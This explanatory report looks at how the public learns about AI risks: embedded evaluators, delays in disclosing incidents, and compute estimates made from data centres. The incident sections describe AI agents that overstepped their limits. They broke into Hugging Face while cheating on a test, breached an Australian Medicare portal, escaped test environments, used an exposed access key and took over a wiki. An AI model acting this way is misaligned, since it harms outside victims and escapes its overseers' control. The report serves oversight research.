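Outside testers have often seen only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before customers see it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which testers can't learn about by testing the model alone.

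In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reason for the kind of reliance on experts that Hardwig describes. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

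On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun this work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR is the only evaluator at the top of a three-level scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, may publish without approval. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader who sees "independently evaluated" should therefore find out the evaluator's level, because if a company can refuse permission to publish, the lack of a bad published result is weak evidence that the evaluator found nothing bad.

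OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests, which are meant to reveal behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it may improve safety without telling the public much.

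Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the project's size and length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists several limits on access.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold some for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
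| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
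| What the evaluator can say about removals | What kind of material the company removed, and whether METR thinks the removal justified | How the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so, which makes it hard for OpenAI to hide that it kept an employee's account out of the report.

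Mowshowitz welcomes the project and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The table supports his argument. An employee can investigate a suspicion even in a part of the company that nobody had agreed to examine, but Apollo may not be able to.

Narrow access suits some questions better than others. One claim Apollo will test is that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers. An evaluator with the training data and intermediate versions of the model could find good evidence against that claim. Another claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Whether an evaluator finds any attempts depends heavily on whether the agreed models and periods include the ones where attempts occurred.

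All of this is voluntary so far, apart from political and public pressure. Legislators have begun to require audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does, although published accounts disagree about when its requirement starts. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of auditors. If audits are mandatory, a developer can't avoid scrutiny just by declining to invite anyone. The requirement helps the public less if the developer can choose a friendly auditor or the findings stay private. A registry would make auditors easier to identify and could eventually help people compare their records, but it wouldn't guarantee that they are competent.

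### When a published verdict is enough

Hardwig's and Goldman's arguments, applied to these arrangements, suggest five conditions under which a layperson can treat an evaluator's published verdict as a fair substitute for the private evidence:

- The verdict identifies the developer, the models and the period it covers.
- The evaluator had the access that this particular claim requires, and lists what it could not check.
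- The developer could not block publication, and readers can see where it removed something.
- The evaluator would not lose much by publishing an unfavourable verdict.
- Another evaluator has reached the same verdict by a separate route, or this one has a record of verdicts that later events bore out.

A verdict that misses one of these is weaker but still has some value. METR's Frontier Risk Report does well on the first. On the second, METR had unusually deep access, and says this let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Its record is short but has started well. METR had found that agents often overstep their limits to finish hard tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. METR had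 described the pattern but did not predict the event, so this is only one point in its favour.

Evaluators' conclusions also go out of date. METR examined models from early 2026 and expected the risk to grow within months, so its reassuring conclusion about large rogue deployments is weak evidence about the models those companies are running in December.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Evaluators depend on developers for access, and one that embarrasses a company may lose it. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious safety problem. An evaluator would find the problem 80% of the time, and never reports one that doesn't exist. If the evaluator always publishes what it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to about 5%. If it withholds half of the problems it finds, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 13%.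 If it withholds all of them, the chance stays at 20%.

In this example, the pressure makes only clean reports less credible. An evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a company has no reason to invent faults, so readers should discount its criticisms only slightly. Evaluators may also have a smaller bias in the other direction, because their donations and importance may depend on people being worried about AI. METR credits generous donors for part of its recent growth, and those donors presumably care about AI risk.

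Money is the easiest part of evaluators' dependence on AI companies to reduce. METR's *Featured Research* page says that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may well do careful work, but readers have less reason to assume so than they do with METR.

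Evaluators' dependence on a developer's staff is harder to remove, because much of what they need to know isn't written down. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes their account. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but employees who believe the two men will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators such as Apollo or METR.

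Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The access is similar, but AI companies take part voluntarily and, unlike banks, can decline to invite evaluators or to renew the arrangement. METR could report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because all four agreed to take part. It has no comparable evidence about a company such as Safe Superintelligence, whose models the public has never seen.

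## Systems the public learns about late

When a system causes trouble between evaluators' reports, or at a developer that doesn't allow evaluators, the public relies on someone to announce it. In 2026, AI agents from several developers accessed outside computer systems without permission, and the public often learned about it weeks or months later.

Four dates matter for each incident: when it happened (E), when the developer knew (D), when the victim or the authorities knew (V) and when the public knew (P). The public's total delay splits into two parts:

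P − E = (D − E) + (P − D)

The first part depends on how closely a developer watches its own systems. The second is how long the developer knew before the public did, and it is negative if a victim goes public before the developer notices anything. V matters because a developer can warn the people affected long before it tells everyone else.

| Case (2026) | Event | Developer knew | Victim or authorities knew | Public knew | First to tell the public |
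|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Week of 13 July; source known 20 July | 16 July; source known 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | 24 September | Australia's Prime Minister |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
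| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | — | Weeks before the public | — | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI model using an exposed access key | 15 May | 25 May | — | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI model adding stray instructions to its summaries | 18 July | 9 August | — | 16 September | OpenAI |

The Anthropic dates come from the Anadolu Agency's report of the company's announcement. Based on those dates, the public didn't learn of the earliest event for about three months or more. Other developers have had incidents too. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* mentions disclosures by Google and Meta, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

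### Where the time went

The Medicare case has the best documented delay, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct who knew what. An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, early on 19 June (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

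The announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took at most 54 days to learn what its agent had done, and at least 29 more to email the Australian government. The government therefore learned of the breach 83 days after it happened, or 84 if the count starts from the American date. The announcement came 14 days after the email, so the government shares responsibility for the public's delay.

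OpenAI emailed its report of the breach to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which caused a delay of a day and a half and lost the company a good deal of goodwill. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Services Australia might never have known about the breach without the email. The harm was small, since the portal held aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records, but a more serious breach could have stayed hidden in the same way.

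Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI discovered the access key incident ten days after it happened, then took another 114 days to publish it in a batch of six reports. For the model that added stray instructions to its summaries, discovery took 22 days and publication another 38.

Another of the six incidents took longer both to discover and to disclose. The Indian Express dates an unauthorised file upload to October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the discovery date for what appears to be the same case. If it is, OpenAI missed the incident for about seven months and then kept it private for nearly four more.

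Better monitoring would have shortened the Medicare delay most, whereas in the access key case OpenAI mainly needed to publish sooner.

### Hugging Face before and after attribution

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own. The public therefore knew about the attack for five days before learning whose models were used.

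During those five days, people could already judge one important risk claim, that an AI system can carry out an intrusion into a working company's network from start to finish, because one had just done so. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach on 20 July as one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack, and nothing OpenAI said the next day weakened that reading. People had only Hugging Face's account to rely on, but a company has little reason to invent a breach of its own systems.

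People could not yet tell how to respond. Hugging Face suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose user had bypassed its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight one. The first possibility would have supported stronger safeguards on commercial models, and the second more caution about publishing weights. Neither was right. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents ran on models it was testing internally, with some safeguards reduced to measure their hacking ability. The obvious remedy was better containment and monitoring of developers' own tests. Anyone who had assumed that one of Hugging Face's two possibilities was right would have ruled out the true explanation.

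Attribution also changed the kind of danger people were discussing. Before 21 July, it was natural to assume that criminals had used AI agents. Afterwards, the event was evidence that a developer could lose control of agents during a test, with nobody directing the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. By the end of July, Fortune (2026) could cite a fuller report from Hugging Face that supported this account. The public then had evidence from the victim as well as the developer, which is much better than evidence from the developer alone.

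The event is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' reassuring judgment about loss of control, because OpenAI was able to shut the models down, but it makes the margin of safety look smaller.

The public knew which company was involved before it knew which system was. OpenAI's first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like an upcoming product. A week later the company clarified that the latter was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, added that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and had driven most of the attack. In between, outsiders were asking for more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging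 Technology, who wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the case.

The August account also makes it harder to say when OpenAI "knew". In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as the August account, describes an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Another alert followed on 5 July, but the leaders handling it did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. The table gives 20 July because OpenAI linked its agents to the attack that day. On 17 July, the company had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. If a journalist had asked that day whether OpenAI's models were responsible, the company could honestly have said that it had no evidence that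 they were.

This matters for anyone who treats a developer's denial as conclusive. Some of OpenAI's employees had part of the evidence, but the people who would have answered the journalist had not put it together. Meanwhile, agents in OpenAI's test environment were still breaking into the company's own systems on 19 July.

### Reasons for waiting

OpenAI said it spent the time between finding the Medicare breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. This explanation has some merit, because a company searching through billions of runs will find many odd events that turn out to be harmless, and each false alarm would waste the supposed victim's time and money.

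However, a company can disclose an incident before it fully understands it. Hugging Face published within days, while it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI went public one day after linking its agents to that attack and called its findings preliminary. It had to correct its description of one model, but that mattered less than telling people five weeks before the full report. By October, OpenAI had stopped defending the Medicare delay. Kwon told the Australian hearing that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about a newer incident within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). A delay of a few days for checking therefore seems reasonable,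 but four weeks seems too long.

Security is a better reason to delay telling the public about a weakness than to delay telling the victim. Announcing an unfixed weakness invites others to exploit it. Keeping the weakness from the public protected the Medicare portal until Services Australia took it offline on the evening of 15 September. But the agency couldn't protect a portal it didn't know was vulnerable, so OpenAI's silence left the weakness open during the four weeks before the email. OpenAI had acted faster in July. On 5 July, it found that agents had taken over an internal installation of Artifactory, a software package manager, and it told the software's maker about the vulnerability the next day.

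Victims may want silence for their own reasons. In a text message on 18 September, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. His staff were still checking logs, which is a legitimate reason to delay. A government agency may also want to avoid embarrassment or control when the news comes out, and outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. A rule that lets the victim decide when to inform the public would still leave the timing to someone with an interest in it.

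None of these reasons explains the wiki incident very well. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers described the incident on 4 September and that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed it. OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In a post that Gizmodo quoted, OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. Standards would help, but a company can publish a short notice without them. OpenAI may have stayed silent because it was unsure what to report, or because it wanted to avoid bad publicity.

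OpenAI published a voluntary timetable on 16 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a target of six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify a third party, have no fixed time limit. A breach like the one in Australia could therefore have no deadline for public disclosure under this timetable, even though OpenAI now promises to tell victims immediately. Any legal deadlines are separate.

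### Models known through a result or a press report

Incidents also reveal models the public would not otherwise have known about. The prototype that drove the attack on Hugging Face and the model that entered the Medicare portal were both unreleased. If they had stayed within their limits, OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to mention either.

A developer may also reveal an unreleased model by publishing its results. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by such a model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI had used the same model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can run that check without using the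 model or trusting OpenAI, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

The manuscripts are good evidence that the model can do difficult mathematics, but finished papers don't show how many problems it failed to solve, so they are poor evidence about its limits. They are even weaker evidence about whether it would be dangerous in another field or would stay within its instructions. The release helps someone judge a risk claim about this model only by providing a minimum estimate of its mathematical ability.

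The public learned of a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra from a news report. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. Without that report, customers might have seen GPT-6.2 arrive in November and never known that OpenAI had rejected its predecessor.

These two routes favour different kinds of information, because companies tend to publish successes, while insiders who talk to journalists are often worried about something. A reader who heard only from the company would probably think its unreleased models safer than they are, and one who heard only from worried insiders might think them more dangerous than they are. Combining both sources helps but doesn't produce a fair sample, because neither chose its examples at random.

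### Incidents missing from the table

Somebody discovered and disclosed every case in the table. It can't include incidents that neither the victim nor the developer noticed, or those that both decided to keep quiet. Zvi makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* about models that escaped their test environments. OpenAI noticed because the models were trying to report that they had finished their tasks. A model that escaped for some other reason might have gone unnoticed.

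Some incidents are certainly missing from the public record. Information Age reported from the hearing that by 6 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was still examining about 50 petabytes of data. The public can name only a few of those organisations. The review covers tests only back to November 2025, so it will not find any earlier incidents.

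The missing cases also make the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose four incidents happen at the start of every month. One becomes public after one month, another after three, another after nine, and the last never does. After six months, people would know about ten of the 24 incidents, with an average delay of 1.8 months. The true average for incidents that eventually come out is 4.3 months. The same bias affects any list compiled while the slowest cases are still hidden, so the 97 days in the Medicare case may be less unusual than they seem.

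For the same reason, the table is a bad way to rank developers. OpenAI accounts for five of its six rows, which could mean that its agents misbehave more often, that it has searched harder or that it has been more willing to publish. OpenAI warned that its six reports in September do not measure how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. A search on that scale had a fair chance of finding such breaches, so the result is useful evidence, even though it comes from the company itself. A company that had neither searched nor reported would also have no breaches on record, but the public would have learned nothing about its agents.

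## What outsiders can detect without the developers' help

A developer that reports nothing still has to buy or rent chips, power them and hire people who know how to use them. Outsiders can find traces of all this. Most of these traces are good evidence of a project's size, but not of what it has produced.

### What each trace reveals

Data centres are easy to spot. A rack of modern AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and the heat must be removed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI site from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), however,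 satellites are unlikely to tell an AI data centre from another kind. These claims can both be true, because it is easier to recognise a data centre than to work out what its computers are doing. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running.

Permits and power records provide some of the missing information. American builders normally need an air quality permit for a data centre, because the backup generators burn diesel. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the owner, the address and the planned buildings. Grid operators sometimes announce large new customers too.

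Outsiders can trace chip sales because so few companies make the parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. It also reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Customs records can reveal some of the rest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show who received the chips or why they wanted them.

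Outsiders can also learn from company accounts. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI infers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that this was OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose what they spent on computing for research when they went public in January 2026. Private companies such as Safe Superintelligence publish no such filings.

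Outsiders can learn less from hiring. Job advertisements and staff profiles can show that a developer exists and roughly what field it works in. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that two would monitor where AI researchers work. But knowing who works for a developer doesn't help anyone judge what it has built.

A released model reveals the most, since people can test it directly.

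| Trace | Who is building | Which system | What it can do | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sometimes the site's owner, less often its user | No | Only a limit on how much training the site could support | Whether the site is running, but not for what |
| Permits and power contracts | Often the owner or builder | No | The same limit, and plans to raise it | No |
| Chip sales and customs records | The buyer of most chips | No | Only how much computing a company could do | No |
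| Company accounts | The company | Rarely | Only how much it spends | Sometimes a rough split between research and customers |
| Hiring | The developer and some of its staff | Rarely | At most a field of work | No |
| Released models | Usually | Usually | Yes, for the released version | Outside use in part, internal use hardly at all |

### How Epoch AI sizes a data centre

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, other databases and its own searches of satellite images. It then counts the cooling units in high-resolution images and estimates how much heat each can remove from features such as the number and size of its fans. The power available to the computers, known as IT power, follows from

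IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same figure.

When Epoch AI's researchers first analysed a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Product specifications suggest that their cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, although its results have stayed between 77% and 118% of the reference values they could find. They tuned the model on those same values, so the match slightly overstates its accuracy. Epoch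 AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Outsiders can combine several kinds of evidence, as in the case of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 2025. By September 2025, images showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. SpaceX later told investors that its first group of chips there used about 210 MW. By June 2026, the visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW. The company's filing implied at least 830 MW for the AI servers, and adding Epoch AI's usual 14% for other computing equipment brings that figure to 946 MW.

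That was still the estimate in November, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2 second in the world. The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, was first with about 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is off by up to a factor of 1.4, its capacity could be anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 MW. The true range is probably narrower, because the company's figures and the images agree, but the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

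The Colossus 2 estimate relies a good deal on figures that investor rules required SpaceX to file, so outsiders didn't make it from images alone. Sites in China are a harder test. On 6 November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The same day it lowered its estimate of the site's power from 184 to 170 MW. Outsiders can evidently estimate the size of a large Chinese site roughly, even if they keep adjusting the figure.

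The larger weakness is incomplete coverage. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI mostly looks for sites that will reach about 100 MW, so many smaller ones are missing. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest known site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

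### From megawatts to training compute

Outsiders can use a site's power to estimate how much training it could support. For a site with 100 MW of IT power, filled with Nvidia H100 chips, Epoch AI's figures are 1,275 watts of server power per chip plus 14% overhead, or about 1,450 watts in total. The site could therefore run about 69,000 chips.

At the 16-bit precision often used in training, each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. No training run keeps every chip fully busy, so suppose it achieves 40% of that. The site then performs

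70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the kind of figure lawmakers use as a threshold, in

10²⁶ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or about 41 days.

Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, so on the same assumptions it could do this in less than three days.

Forty per cent is somewhat high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, but for Chinese companies' chips, which move data more slowly than H100s. On the other hand, Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

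| Assumption changed | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 41 days |
| Chips achieve 15% or 35% of their top speed | 110 or 47 days |
| Site's power is 1.4 times higher or lower than estimated | 30 or 58 days |
| Training uses 8-bit numbers | 21 days |
| Only 5% of the site's computing goes into the run | More than two years |

The last row matters most, but satellite images can't settle it because the same chips can train a model, run small experiments or answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other work. The shares at MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. The two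 OpenAI estimates together suggest that final training runs take about 5% of the company's computing, but this is only a rough guide because it mixes two years and treats spending as if it were computing operations. The figure also covers the company as a whole, and any one site could devote all or none of its chips to a single run.

Outsiders may not know which developers are using a data centre. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the power of Google's Omaha site at 237 MW and marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Developers often keep their rental agreements secret, so someone who has found a data centre and measured it accurately may still not know who is building what there.

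Adding up a developer's computing across all its sites helps a little. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million, but that estimate starts from power figures OpenAI itself published. For Anthropic, the main evidence was a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that it thought Anthropic had about three-quarters as much capacity as OpenAI. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or late growth could explain the difference, or OpenAI's memo could be wrong, since OpenAI also seems to have been working from estimates.

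Estimating a released model's training compute is also difficult. Where developers give no details, Epoch AI has estimated it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2 on models whose compute it knew. It did not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. Most frontier models are now reasoning models, which may be one reason why there still seems to be no published estimate, beyond informal guesses, for any closed frontier model released in 2026. In July the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

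Even an accurate estimate of a model's training compute would not show what the model could do. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5 was the stronger model.

### Looking for undeclared projects

All these estimates start with a site that somebody has already noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well outsiders could find unnoticed sites. They imagine an international agreement to monitor every large collection of AI chips, and divide enforcement into stopping misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous system falls.

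Their central estimate is that a site with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, drawing about 10 MW, is still mostly detectable, chiefly from satellite images. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. An earlier study they cite estimated that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A government could check that many one by one.

The estimate covers only specialised AI chips and considers what is technically possible, leaving aside whether laws or companies would get in the way. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared sites ten times as large, though they think it would be difficult to hide one of that size. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, which shows that detection is possible at that scale. Smaller sites might be detectable too.

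They also use chip sales to limit how large a hidden project could be. After excluding chips whose owners could probably be identified with further work, they are left with around a million unaccounted for. This limit is very loose, because a million chips would fill one of the world's largest data centres. The chips are also more likely to be spread among many ordinary buyers than gathered in one secret place.

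The 10 MW figure is more reassuring when combined with the conversion above. With 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, a developer would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and about four years to match Grok 4. A secret project to train a frontier model from scratch would therefore probably need a site large enough for outsiders to find. In the earlier example, this is a reason to lower *n*, the number of hidden developers, but it doesn't help much in estimating *p*, the chance that any one of them has crossed a danger threshold. Companies such as Safe Superintelligence still count towards *n*, since they may rent space in a shared data centre.

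The reassurance is also temporary, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today needed a tenth of that in future, the same 10 MW site could train it in a month.

### What intelligence agencies could learn

Nearly everything above uses public records or images that anyone can buy, but governments have other methods too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists infrared satellites and the sensing techniques that intelligence agencies already use to look for underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten add intercepted communications and human sources, though they don't estimate how much agencies could find by combining all these methods, because so little about this is public.

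Some of the extra methods could fill the empty columns in the table of traces. An employee or an intercepted message could reveal which model a company is training or how that model did on a test of hacking ability, which a satellite image can't. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers, who can also give the public this kind of information.

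Governments can also demand documents and visit sites within their own borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests identifying suspect sites from suppliers' records, news reports and satellite images, then inspecting them. Journalists and researchers can look for suspect sites too, but have no right to enter them. They depend on governments for permits, customs figures and company filings, which are available only where a state publishes them. A state that wanted to keep its own AI project secret could withhold all three, leaving the public with satellite images and leaks.

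The public can't tell how much better informed the agencies are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts an estimate from outside and expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible one. An official who announces that no foreign project is close to the American frontier may be relying on excellent intelligence or on roughly the same satellite images that Epoch AI buys, and would have good reasons not to say which.

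## Disclosure by developers

A developer already knows which model it is training and what its own tests have found, so it can tell outsiders in a page what they could never work out from satellite images. How useful a disclosure is depends on four things:

- who receives it (the public, a regulator, an evaluator or the victim of an incident);
- what it covers (one model, one incident or the company's general practice);
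- when it arrives (before training, at release or after something has gone wrong);
- whether anyone outside the company checks it.

Anyone can read OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it rests mostly on the company's own tests. OpenAI emailed only one Australian agency about the Medicare breach, 83 days after it happened. The agency's staff had better grounds for belief than the card's readers because they could confirm the weakness in their portal themselves.

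Developers make most of their public disclosures when they release a model or later. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training as well, and to be open about how they did it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what they could share before a training run begins, including the expected dates, the training compute, the kind of data, the location of the data centre, the expected capabilities and the names of the testers.

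Outsiders could check some of these figures against one another. Capability tends to rise fairly regularly with compute and data, so they would have reason to question a company that reported a very large training run but expected only a modestly capable model. They could also compare the reported size of a data centre with their own estimates.

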